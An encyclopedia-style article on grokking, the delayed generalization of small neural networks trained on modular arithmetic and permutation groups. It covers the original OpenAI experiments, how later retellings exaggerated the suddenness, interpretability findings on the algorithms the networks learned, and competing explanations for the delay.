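# Grokking: late generalization in neural networks, and its use as a warning of abrupt capability jumps

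## What did the OpenAI team find, and how did the story spread?

Grokking is generalization that occurs long after a neural network has fitted its training data. A team at OpenAI (Alethea Power, Yuri Burda, Harri Edwards, Igor Babuschkin and Vedant Misra) reported it in 2021 and 2022, in small networks trained on arithmetic tables. The networks soon answered every training example correctly but did no better than chance on examples the team had held back. After much more training on the same examples, they answered the held-back ones correctly too. The team took the name from Robert Heinlein's 1961 novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*, in which "grok" is a Martian word for understanding something so thoroughly that one merges with it.

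The result surprised people because practitioners usually stop training once a network has mastered its training examples and no longer improves on new ones. It also interested people who worry about AI safety, because it seemed to show a capability appearing without warning. How far it supports that concern depends on what is meant by "sudden".

### A table with gaps

Modular arithmetic uses a fixed set of numbers that wraps around, as hours do on a clock, where three hours after 11 o'clock is 2 o'clock. With only the numbers 0 to 4, 3 + 4 equals 2. Here is the addition table for those five numbers, with five answers missing.

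| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | ? | 3 | 4 |
| **1** | 1 | ? | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| **2** | 2 | 3 | 4 | ? | 1 |
| **3** | ? | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **4** | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | ? |

The twenty filled cells are the training set, the examples a network learns from. The five question marks are the test set, which the OpenAI paper calls the validation set. At each training step, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to improve its answers to the training examples. The algorithm doesn't use the test cells. In a September 2022 talk, recorded in Girl Geek X's *OpenAI Lightning Talks (Video + Transcript)* (2022), Power compared the test cells to pop quizzes that the network forgets immediately, so the same questions are new every time.

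A network can get all twenty filled cells right by memorizing each one as a separate fact, but this doesn't help it with 2 + 3. Generalization means filling in the question marks correctly, which takes some grasp of the rule, or at least of a regularity such as 2 + 3 and 3 + 2 having the same answer.

Two common ways to score the answers are accuracy, the share that are right, and loss, a continuous measure of error that also counts confidence. A network gives every possible answer a probability, and the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability on the right answer. Suppose that probability rises from 1% to 15% while some wrong answer stays at 20%. The network still gets the question wrong, so accuracy does not change, but the loss falls from about 4.6 to 1.9. Loss can also get worse while accuracy stays the same, if the network becomes more confident in its wrong answers. Power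 described this pattern in the talk, saying that test loss kept climbing while test accuracy stayed at the bottom, and that the loss came back down only much later.

Weight decay shrinks the weights a little at every training step. A weight stays large only if the training examples keep pushing it up, so weight decay favours solutions with a small weight norm, a measure of the weights' overall size.

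### Division modulo 97

The team used bigger tables, which covered the numbers 0 to 96 for the modular tasks. They wrote each cell as an equation of five symbols: a number, an operation, another number, an equals sign and the answer. Each number had its own arbitrary symbol instead of digits, so nothing in the input showed that 31 and 32 were neighbours. The network had to predict the last symbol. It was a transformer, the architecture behind today's chatbots, but a tiny one with two layers and about 400,000 parameters.

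The run that became famous was on division modulo 97. Modulo 5, for example, 1 divided by 2 is 3, because 2 × 3 = 6 and 6 wraps around to 1. Modulo 97, there are 9,312 such equations, leaving out division by zero, and the team trained a network on half of them. Training accuracy was near perfect before step 1,000. Test accuracy showed little sign of generalization until about step 100,000 and was near perfect only after almost 1,000,000 steps.

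The figure that plots this run has a logarithmic time axis, on which every tenfold increase in steps takes up the same width. On an axis from 10 to 1,000,000 steps, the first 1,000 steps fill two fifths of the width, although they are a thousandth of the run. The stretch from 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps is 90% of the run but fills only one fifth of the width. Test accuracy rises within that last fifth, so the rise looks abrupt.

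On a linear axis 20 centimetres wide, memorization would be over within a fifth of a millimetre. The flat stretch would end at about two centimetres, and the climb from chance to near perfection would take up the remaining eighteen. The climb may have steeper and flatter parts, and runs with other settings may rise faster. The logarithmic axis was a reasonable choice, since a linear one could not show both events. But in this run the rise, though it started remarkably late, took most of the training time.

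The long delay in the headline run was partly deliberate. In most experiments, the team used weight decay and stopped at 100,000 steps. For this run, they left out weight decay and allowed a million steps to show how late generalization can begin. If they had stopped at 100,000 steps, they would have seen only memorization.

In the team's other experiments, the delay depended heavily on the settings, above all on the amount of training data. The team measured the effect of data on a task of composing permutations, which means working out the result of two successive reshufflings of five objects. When the training set held around 25–30% of the table, each percentage point less added 40–50% to the median time to generalize. These increases compound, so going from 30% down to 25% multiplies that time by between five and eight, while the time needed to fit the training set hardly changes. With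 a larger share of the table, the training and test curves stay close together and there is little delay.

Weight decay more than halved the data the networks needed. The learning rate, which is the size of each training adjustment, had to stay within a range of about one order of magnitude for the networks to generalize, according to the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of alignment research by Rohin Shah of DeepMind. The networks never learned some operations within the allowed number of steps. The newsletter's example is x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, which they failed to learn even with 95% of the table to train on.

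In another experiment, the team replaced some of the training answers with answers from other equations. Every network still reached 100% training accuracy, including on the wrong answers, at about the same time as before. Up to 1,000 wrong answers did little harm to generalization, though larger numbers hindered it significantly. The networks therefore had spare capacity for memorizing, so a lack of capacity cannot explain why many of them found the rule.

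### How the story spread

The work first appeared on 7 May 2021 at Math-AI, a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR. The workshop's *Call for Papers* (2021) limited papers to four pages plus appendices, and its *Accepted Papers* lists "Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets" with Edwards as first author. The Alignment Newsletter covered it that August. The longer preprint followed in January 2022, with Power as first author.

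Within a week, *Grokking Grokking* (2022), a blog post that calls its ideas mostly speculative, described "a sudden phase change" towards low test loss. *Learning After Overfitting*, a summary from the education company deeplearning.ai, made a very steep dependence on data look mild. It reported that a network given 30% as many examples needed roughly 45% more training steps, but the paper found a 40–50% increase for each percentage point of data removed. Neel Nanda then explained on Twitter and on LessWrong, a forum with many readers in AI safety, how one such network does addition. Academic interest also grew, and the *‘grokking (NN)’ directory* on Gwern Branwen's website lists more than thirty later papers and posts on grokking and related subjects.

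Articles for a wider public came next. In 2023, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues built *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, an interactive article for Google's PAIR group. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* opened with grokking in March 2024. Quanta Magazine published *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* a month later, and Communications of the ACM published *Training Neural Networks to Grok* the same year. The table compares these four articles and the early newsletter on three of the conditions that mattered in the experiments.

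| Retelling | Amount of data | Weight decay | Operations never learned | Words for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Newsletter | yes | yes | yes | "almost immediately" |
| Pearce and colleagues | yes | yes | no | "suddenly flipped" |
| MIT Technology Review | no | no | no | "all of a sudden" |
| Quanta Magazine | no | yes, as "regularization" | no | "suddenly" |
| Communications of the ACM | yes, as a "small dataset" | no | no | "suddenly had a lightbulb moment" |

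Accounts written for larger audiences included fewer of the experiment's conditions but still described the improvement as sudden. Even the newsletter, the most careful of the five about conditions, reports that test accuracy went from chance to perfect "almost immediately", although the same passage gives the run's length as a million updates. None of the five mentions the logarithmic axis or that the team chose the headline run's settings to bring out the delay.

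Two of them qualify the word "sudden" further down. Pearce and colleagues call grokking "a contingent phenomenon" that goes away unless model size, weight decay and data size are right, and they note that most weights in their small model moved smoothly from one solution to the other. Quanta Magazine quotes Nanda making a similar point and warns that researchers had studied only extremely small networks.

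Some retellings changed details in ways that make the finding sound broader than it was. MIT Technology Review calls the network a language model, in an article about systems with up to a trillion parameters. The network shares their architecture, but it had 400,000 parameters and was trained only on five-symbol equations. Communications of the ACM credits it with near-perfect prediction on "all types of test data", but the test questions were the missing cells of the same table it had trained on. Quanta Magazine says generalization wins out if training includes regularization, a family of techniques that includes weight decay. That fits the later research the article covers, but the network in the headline run generalized without weight decay.

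### The run that someone forgot to stop

Most popular versions of the story begin with an accident. The earliest detailed account comes from a talk Power gave in September 2022, sixteen months after the workshop. In that account, a coworker went on vacation and forgot to stop an experiment of this kind. When he came back a week later, the network had kept training and had learned the task.

Quanta Magazine quotes the talk and adds that automatic testing alerted the rest of the team to the unexpected accuracy. MIT Technology Review's account doesn't mention a vacation. It says Burda and Edwards both forgot about some experiments, left them running for "days rather than hours", and were surprised when they came back. Communications of the ACM says only that the team accidentally left its model training. By December 2025, the episode had its own chapter, "An Accidental Discovery at OpenAI",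 in Welch Labs' video *The most complex model we actually understand* (2025). The video's description says that its maker could not reach the team about the origin story, and links to a recorded talk as the source.

The video prompted someone to ask on the forum Hacker News, "Who discovered grokking and why is the name hard to find?" They had looked for the vacationer's name in the paper and reported that the word "vacation" does not appear there. No version of the vacation story names the vacationer.

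Some run probably did go on longer than anyone intended. Power, who was on the team, said so publicly, and MIT Technology Review also reported it. The details about the vacation and the single absent-minded colleague come from one talk, and the accounts differ on how many people were involved. Whether those details are right matters little scientifically. Power said in the same talk that the team recreated the effect many times, on a wide variety of tasks and with two independent implementations, and the million-step run in the paper was deliberate.

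The anecdote does suggest a moral about persistence, which Power drew openly in a talk called "If At First You Don't Succeed, Try Try Again" that encouraged listeners to apply for jobs in AI. This may be sound advice for people, but it doesn't fit all the experiments. Some networks never found the rule, even though they had 95% of a table to learn from and used their full training budget.

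## What happens inside the network before its test accuracy rises?

A network's weights can change a great deal while its test accuracy stays flat. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the algorithm that one grokking network had learned, then traced when it formed during training. Much of it had formed before test accuracy rose.

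The network was a single-layer transformer trained to add two numbers modulo 113. The team trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, using weight decay, for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training set). It soon answered every training example correctly, but its test accuracy came close to 100% only after around 10,000 epochs.

### Addition by rotation

The network represents each number as a rotation. With only the numbers 0 to 4, each step is 72°, so 3 is a rotation of 216° and 4 is a rotation of 288°. Together they make 504°, which is one full turn plus 144°. That is the rotation for 2, so 3 + 4 = 2 modulo 5.

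The network stores each angle as two coordinates, its cosine and its sine. If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, two identities from school trigonometry give the coordinates of the sum:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The coordinates of 3 are (−0.81, −0.59) and those of 4 are (0.31, −0.95). The identities combine them into (−0.81, 0.59), the coordinates of 144°. The network then scores every candidate answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals 1 when c is correct and is lower otherwise. It outputs the candidate with the highest total score.

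The total matters because the network uses several circles at once, each with the numbers in a different order. At frequency 1, each number is 72° further round than the one before. At frequency 2, it is 144° further round, so the order around the circle is 0, 3, 1, 4, 2. These are the scores for 3 + 4:

| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
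| Frequency 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer leads its neighbours by 0.69. With both frequencies, it leads every other answer by 2.5, because numbers close together on one circle are far apart on the other.

Modulo 113, the circles are more crowded, and a single frequency separates the answers badly. At frequency 14, each number is 14/113 of a turn past the previous one. Eight steps make 112/113 of a turn, almost back to the start, so an answer wrong by 8 scores 0.998. At frequency 35, the same answer scores −0.990. An answer wrong by 16 scores high at both frequencies but below −0.5 at frequency 52. The network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the answer wrong by 8 would score about 1.4.

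The network uses only five of the 56 available frequencies. A proof in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why so few are enough. If frequencies are chosen at random, the number needed for the correct answer to score well above the others grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

### How the team checked the algorithm

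Nanda and colleagues found the five frequencies by using a Fourier transform to split the network's weights and outputs into waves. Only six frequencies had any appreciable size in the weights that turn numbers into coordinates, and only five of those mattered in later parts of the network. Of the 512 neurons in the middle of the network, 433 each mostly followed a single frequency. Five cosine terms accounted for 95% of the variation in the final scores.

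To test whether the network uses the pattern in its weights to get its answers, the team deleted frequencies from the output and measured the loss again. Deleting any one of the five raised the loss substantially. Deleting any other single frequency did no harm, and deleting everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%. The network was already getting almost every answer right, so this drop reflected greater confidence in the correct answers. It suggests that the rest of the output was mild interference.

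Four more runs with different random starting weights produced the same algorithm, each with its own three or four frequencies. The approach also appears outside transformers. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) describes a similarly small set of frequencies in recurrent networks, which read their inputs one after another.

### Memorization, circuit formation and cleanup

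Once the team knew the five frequencies, they could test versions of the network from any point in training. They used two measures:

- Restricted loss is the loss after deleting everything except the five frequencies from the output. It falls as the rotation circuit becomes able to answer questions by itself.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training set after deleting only the five frequencies. It stays low for as long as memorization can handle the training examples without the circuit.

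Both are progress measures, meaning they change while the test score stays flat and are causally linked to its later rise. Together they divide the training run into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | low | high | starts to fall | rises |
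| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | low | drops | keeps falling | levels off |

In the middle phase, the network still answers the training examples correctly but changes how it computes the answers. Excluded loss rises, which means that these answers depend increasingly on the rotation circuit. The weight norm falls at the same time, which suggests that weight decay drives the change.

Test accuracy lags because the network adds the contributions of the circuit and the memorizing weights. On a training example, both favour the right answer. On an unseen pair, the circuit still does, but the memorizing weights add noise, which is stronger at first. Accuracy on unseen pairs can rise only once weight decay has shrunk the memorizing weights during cleanup. When the team imitated cleanup by keeping only the five frequencies in a partly trained network, its accuracy improved before the intact network's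 did.

These results count against the idea, from the blog post *Grokking Grokking*, that the network wanders at random among solutions that fit the training set until it finds one that generalizes. If it did, restricted and excluded loss should show no trend before then, but each moved in a consistent direction for thousands of epochs. The team also computed each update from the whole training set, so random sampling added no noise to drive such a walk.

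In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) increased the power of the noise a hundredfold in networks that learn to compose permutations, and the delay changed by a factor of only 1.10. Chance may still decide which frequencies a network ends up with. Nanda and colleagues think that random starting weights most likely already contain rough fragments of many circuits and that training strengthens the useful ones. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) develops a similar "lottery ticket" explanation for two-layer networks.

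The test loss fell during the last third of the 14,000 epochs, but the network had already been changing through 8,000 epochs of circuit formation. This hidden change sped up when cleanup began. The restricted loss curve bends at that point, and the weights concentrate on a few frequencies much faster from then on.

### Why the measures gave no advance warning

The team chose the five frequencies by examining the finished network, so nobody could have computed these versions of restricted and excluded loss during the original run. They mention a variant that avoids this problem by calculating excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the largest value. Its curves look broadly similar, but someone using it would still need to know in advance that the network would solve the task with frequencies.

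The measures also did not predict when test accuracy would rise. They showed that a circuit was forming, but there was no known threshold at which it would dominate the network's output. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the analysis took a lot of manual work and that the measures are specific to small networks on one task.

Even a closely related task can need a different measure. Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues studied other modular operations in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024). For addition, a good indicator was how few frequencies dominate the weights, while for multiplication it was whether the weights lean towards cosines or sines.

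### Clock and Pizza

Networks can also solve the same task in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained many small networks on addition modulo 59. Some used the rotation algorithm, which the team named the Clock. Others also placed the numbers on circles but combined them by a different method, named the Pizza.

A Pizza network takes the point halfway between the two numbers. On a clock face, the point halfway between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the point halfway between 12 and 4. Both pairs add up to 4 on a clock. Every pair with that sum has its midpoint on the line through 2 and 8, so the line identifies the sum. The areas closest to each line look like two opposite slices of a pizza.

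The method fails when two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line and so doesn't identify the sum. On a clock face, 1 and 7 add up to 8, while 2 and 8 add up to 10, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre. Pizza networks compensate by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. A Pizza network got 32.8% of answers right when the team kept only one circle, and 91.4% with three.

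The weak spot also helps to tell the two algorithms apart. For a given frequency, their scores for a candidate c are:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor makes a Pizza network's score for the right answer depend on how far apart the two inputs are. Zhong and colleagues measured this dependence with a quantity they call distance irrelevance, which runs from 0 to 1 and is low when the distance matters. It was 0.17 in their example Pizza network and 0.85 in their example Clock network.

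Another test measured how the score responds to a small nudge to either input's coordinates. Taking a midpoint treats both inputs alike, so the two responses should match, whereas in the Clock's multiplication they generally differ. The responses were 99% similar in the Pizza network and 33% similar in the Clock network.

The algorithm a network learned depended on its design. The Clock requires multiplying coordinates, which a transformer can do with attention, the mechanism that sets how much weight each input gets. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which ordinary neurons compute easily. When the team gradually changed attention from fixed to fully adjustable, networks switched from Pizza to Clock within a narrow range of settings. Wider networks switched only when attention was more adjustable, and some networks seemed to mix the two algorithms.

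Many networks fitted neither description. Only about a third of the one-layer networks, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, met the team's strict criterion for circular coordinates. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the team left their algorithms for later work. A perfect test score is therefore little evidence of which algorithm a network uses, and a progress measure designed for one algorithm may not suit another.

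### Matrices or cosets?

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set with a rule for combining any two members such that every combination can be undone. Another is S5, the 120 ways of reordering five objects, which the OpenAI team used for its permutation task. Two teams examined the same kind of network trained on S5 and reached different conclusions about how the network works.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) propose that the network combines two reorderings by multiplying matrices. Mathematicians can assign a matrix, a square grid of numbers, to each reordering so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined reordering. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for reorderings a and b and multiplies them. For each candidate answer c, it then multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes c and adds up the numbers on the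 diagonal. That sum is largest when c is the combination of a and b. In modular addition the matrices are rotations and the sum is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the rotation algorithm is a special case.

There are several ways to represent the reorderings in S5 as matrices. Chughtai and colleagues' main network used two of them, one with 4 × 4 matrices and one that records only whether a reordering takes an even or odd number of swaps. Together they explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's scores. The team built restricted and excluded loss from these matrices and found the same three phases of training, so the method works beyond modular addition. But networks with different random starting weights used different sets of matrices, and different numbers of sets.

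Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and found no sign of matrix multiplication beyond the simple even-or-odd part. They argue that the network works by elimination. The 120 reorderings can be split into five equal blocks, called cosets, according to where the first object ends up. Doing the same for each of the five objects gives 25 blocks, and knowing which of them contain a reordering identifies it. A typical neuron adds one number that depends on a to another that depends on b. The two cancel out when the combined reordering belongs to a particular block, so when the neuron fires, it rules that block out.

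One of their experiments favours the coset account over the matrix account. The neurons pass on positive sums but turn negative ones into zero, so each neuron misses some of the cases it should rule out. If the coset account is right, neurons that output the absolute value of the sum should do better. The team made this change in 128 trained networks, and the average loss fell from about two millionths to less than one trillionth. The matrix account does not predict this improvement. They add that most of Chughtai and colleagues' evidence fits the coset account equally well, because a network that counts shared cosets produces scores that resemble the matrix sums.

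### Attempts to reconcile the accounts

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, conclude that both teams described individual neurons correctly but missed how the neurons work together. A small set of points connects the two accounts. The matrices only swap these points among themselves, much as rotating a tetrahedron moves its corners onto one another. For S5, a typical set has five evenly spaced points in four dimensions, and the reorderings that send a given point to the same place form a coset.

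To test this, Wu and colleagues turned each explanation into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. The better the explanation, the more work the program can skip while still giving a useful guarantee. They trained 100 networks on S5. The program based on their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them but nothing for roughly half, and the one based on cosets guaranteed nothing for any. They caution that a failed guarantee is only weak evidence against an explanation, since the minimum the program calculates may be too low. They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network where the coset explanation cannot hold. The results went in the same direction, so those interventions are weaker evidence for the coset explanation than they seemed. On this evidence the combined explanation is the best of the three,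 but Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of their networks.

McCracken and colleagues try to unify the Clock, Pizza and coset explanations. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which can identify a number from several remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a coset, and only one number below 91 is in both cosets. A prime such as 113 can't be split into smaller factors this way, but a neuron with one frequency still fires for a block of numbers that are close together on the circle for that frequency. They call this block an approximate coset, and several approximate cosets with different frequencies together identify the answer.

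The researchers found this pattern in Clock networks, Pizza networks and networks without attention, with up to four layers. The shared template leaves out the step where Clock multiplies and Pizza averages, so whether these networks all learn "the same algorithm" depends on how much detail the description includes. The template's extension to all groups is still a conjecture, and the researchers did not test it on groups between the simplest and the most complex.

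Researchers previously had to examine a finished network before they could measure its progress. In the most recent attempt to solve this problem, Jeong and colleagues use a group's multiplication table to calculate, before training, where the network's internal coordinates should end up. For S5, this target takes up 16 of 120 dimensions and matches the coset circuit that earlier teams had found. For modular addition, the same calculation gives the cosine and sine of a frequency.

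In 20 ordinary runs on S5, every network had memorized its training set by step 390, but the median run took 64,050 steps to generalize. The share of the coordinates in the target began at about 13%, the level expected by chance, and started rising long before test accuracy did. It was typically 55% when test accuracy reached 95%. Two interventions showed that the link was causal. Rotating the coordinates towards the target at step 5,000 cut the remaining delay by a factor of 2.2, and confining them to the target from the start cut the median time to generalize to 150 steps.

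A formula fitted only to runs with a head start predicted a median time of 63,158 steps for ordinary runs, within 1.4% of the true figure. Individual runs ranged from 27,600 to 160,500 steps, and eight of the 20 generalized fully without getting close to the target. The calculation also requires a task with a known group structure, because the target is undefined without one.

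## Why does generalization come late, and under what conditions?

The network trained by Nanda and colleagues formed a circuit over about 8,000 epochs before its test accuracy rose. The best-supported explanations of such delays rely on weight decay, which most grokking experiments use. Researchers have proposed other explanations for runs without weight decay, such as the OpenAI team's headline run.

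### Shrinking weights

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, trace the delay to the weight norm. They trained networks with the norm fixed at each of many values and plotted training and test loss against the norm. Training loss is high when the weights are very small but near zero at every larger norm, so its curve looks like an L. Test loss is lowest in a middle range and rises on both sides, like a U. Above that range, a network can easily fit the training set in ways that fail on other examples.

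A network that starts with large weights soon reaches one of these poor solutions. Its training loss is then almost zero, so the training examples hardly change the weights. Weight decay keeps shrinking the weights, and test accuracy improves once their norm reaches the middle range.

If decay acts alone, we can calculate the wait. Each step shrinks every weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, that is 0.1% per step, so shrinking the norm fourfold takes ln(4)/0.001, or about 1,390 steps. With a tenth of the decay, it takes about 13,900 steps. The starting norm matters less because the wait grows with its logarithm, so a sixteenfold reduction takes twice as long as a fourfold one.

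Liu and colleagues confirmed the inverse relation between weight decay and delay in transformers trained on addition modulo 113, over a roughly hundredfold range of decay values. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, found the same relation in 293 runs on several tasks, but their formula's predictions of the delay, made at the moment of memorization, were off by 35% on average.

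Weight decay alone would also produce a shorter delay than the one observed. Nanda and colleagues' network used the same learning rate and weight decay as the example above, but took around 10,000 steps to generalize. In Liu and colleagues' fuller analysis, the norm stops falling freely once further shrinking would raise the training loss. After that, it can fall only as the network finds a better internal representation of the numbers.

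The team used this account to produce grokking on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits on which networks normally generalize early. They cut the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and enlarged the initial weights, ninefold in one set of runs. The network fitted the training images quickly, but its accuracy on new digits improved much later. A network trained on 1,000 film reviews, with initial weights six times the usual size, fitted them within 100 steps and began to generalize around step 1,000, though its improvement was less sharp than in arithmetic.

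They also nearly removed grokking from modular addition by starting a transformer with slightly smaller weights than usual and holding the norm of its weights constant. Training and test accuracy then rose together. This is good evidence that the norm, or something that changes with it, controls the delay.

Networks trained on arithmetic grok even without enlarged initial weights. One proposed explanation is that the network's representations of numbers start out random, so it has to fit each pair of numbers separately, which takes large weights. Once the representations are in a useful order, much smaller weights are enough, so a normal initial weight norm is too large. Image representations need less reorganizing because a network can classify most digits correctly from the raw pixels.

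### The cost of memorizing

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, offer a reason why the rule needs smaller weights than memorization. They compare circuits by the size of the logits each produces at a given weight norm. Logits are the raw scores that a network turns into probabilities, and larger ones mean more confident answers. Training pushes logits up while weight decay pushes weights down, so the circuit that produces larger logits at the same norm gradually replaces the other.

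Memorizing becomes less efficient as the training set grows, because the network must store each new example. A circuit for the rule already handles new examples, so its efficiency stays the same. There should therefore be a critical dataset size above which the rule circuit is more efficient than the memorizing one. Grokking occurs above that size if the memorizing circuit also forms faster than the rule circuit. In a simulation with two ready-made circuits, the delay disappeared when both grew at the same speed.

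They tested several predictions on addition modulo 113:

- **Cost.** Networks trained on random answers, which they could only memorize, needed a larger norm to produce the same logits as the dataset grew. Networks that relied almost entirely on the rotation algorithm did not.
- **Ungrokking.** The team trained networks on the full table, then continued on a small part of it. Below a certain size, test accuracy fell from near perfect to near zero. The strength of weight decay made almost no difference to where this happened, as the theory predicts.
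- **Semi-grokking.** Near the critical size, both circuits might survive and produce middling accuracy. Of 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 of the 12,769 pairs, at least six clearly ended this way, one of them at 83%. Others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalizing fully.

Ungrokking is the strongest result, because the team predicted an effect that, as far as they knew, nobody had reported. It is also abrupt with respect to dataset size rather than training time, since a small change in the amount of data determines whether the network still generalizes. Semi-grokking is weaker evidence, because the theory allows for it but doesn't require it, and the team looked for it only in modular addition.

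The theory does not explain why the circuit for the rule forms more slowly, or why the delay grows so steeply as data become scarce. Varma and colleagues say the theory's biggest limitation is its reliance on weight decay. They suspect that ordinary training also favours efficient circuits, but more weakly, which would explain why grokking can happen without weight decay but takes longer.

### Grokking without weight decay

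In *The Slingshot Mechanism* (2022), Thilak, Littwin and colleagues studied modular division without weight decay. They used Adam, a common training algorithm that divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient (the signal for how to change that weight). Adam therefore magnifies gradients that have been tiny for a long time, up to a limit set by a small constant called epsilon.

"The Slingshot Mechanism" (Thilak et al., 2022) describes a network that fitted its training set by about step 300 but whose test accuracy began to improve only after step 100,000. In between, the network went through repeated cycles, called slingshots, in which the norm of its last layer grew fast and then levelled off as the training loss spiked. Test accuracy tended to jump when a slingshot occurred. With a large epsilon, the constant that the Adam optimizer adds to the denominator of each update,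 there were no slingshots, and the network had not generalized after 500,000 steps. But a larger epsilon also makes all late updates smaller, so this experiment can't show that the spikes caused generalization.

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, produced grokking without Adam or weight decay. In lazy training, a network's weights barely move, and it fits the data by recombining the features its random starting weights compute, much as a linear model would. In rich training, it learns new features.

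The main task was to predict the square of a weighted sum of D inputs. This takes on the order of D² examples with the network's starting features, but only on the order of D if the network learns the right feature. When the number of examples is between these two, a lazy network, which changes its features only slowly, can fit its training set and still fail on new examples until it learns the feature. Multiplying the network's output by a large constant makes training lazier, because tiny weight changes then have large effects. Raising this constant lengthened the delay, and lowering it removed the delay. The weight norm rose during training, so a falling norm cannot explain the result.

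Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, asked why many networks never generalize without weight decay. They found that once a network gets every training example right, its updates mostly scale up all its logits, which lowers the loss without changing any answer. Eventually, numerical rounding stops the network from learning.

The rounding happens in softmax, the formula that turns logits into probabilities by taking exponentials and dividing by their sum. Suppose the sum is scaled so that the right answer contributes 1. If the right answer's logit is 17 above all the others combined, the other answers add about 0.00000004, and standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds the total to exactly 1. The loss and the gradient for the right answer then become zero, which the team calls softmax collapse.

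"Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability" describes a network trained without weight decay on 40% of the addition table modulo 113, whose test accuracy stayed at chance. When softmax was replaced with a function that grows more slowly, the same kind of network grokked, even though its weight norm rose. Removing the part of each update that only scales up the logits let networks generalize with hardly any delay. So in these networks, scaling up the logits delayed generalization, and rounding errors in softmax then prevented it altogether.

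*Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows that slingshots come from the same rounding error. Calculating just the loss in 64-bit arithmetic was enough to make the spikes disappear. During a collapse, gradients are so small that Adam magnifies whatever remains. When the right answer's gradient suddenly returns for a few examples, the next update is typically about 50 times larger than the one before. In modular division, the spikes still coincided with steps up in test accuracy.

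*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) reports that whether the spikes help depends on the network. In networks that rescale their internal signals before the output layer and have no weight decay, a spike enlarges the weights, so later updates are proportionally smaller. This acts like an accidental cut in the learning rate and can be useful. In other networks, a spike does harm. On a² + b² modulo 97 without weight decay, one spike reduced test accuracy from 61% to 23%, while a network with the corrected formula continued improving to 85%.

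### Which explanations conflict?

The explanations rest on different kinds of experiment.

| Explanation | Weight decay in the key experiments | Weight norm during generalization | What shortened or removed the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | mostly yes | falls | smaller initial weights and a fixed norm |
| Circuit efficiency | yes | falls in the simulation | equal learning speeds, in the simulation |
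| Slingshots | no | last layer grows in bursts | a smaller epsilon |
| Lazy to rich | no | rises | a smaller output scale |
| Softmax collapse | no | rises | removing updates that only scale up the logits |

Grokking doesn't require a falling weight norm, because Kumar and colleagues and Prieto and colleagues both observed it while the norm was rising. It doesn't require slingshots either, since it occurs with plain gradient descent and occurred without slingshots in most of Varma and colleagues' runs.

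Many of the other explanations are compatible. Kumar and colleagues argue that large initial weights delay generalization because they make training lazy, which would explain the *Omnigrok* results without a special role for the weight norm. They also eliminated grokking in a transformer like Nanda and colleagues' by changing only its output scale. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) treats weight decay as triggering or speeding up the shift from lazy to rich training. Weight decay also limits the growth of logits, which helps prevent softmax collapse. Initial norm and laziness usually change together, so these experiments don't settle which matters more. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still describes the norm's causal role as unclear.

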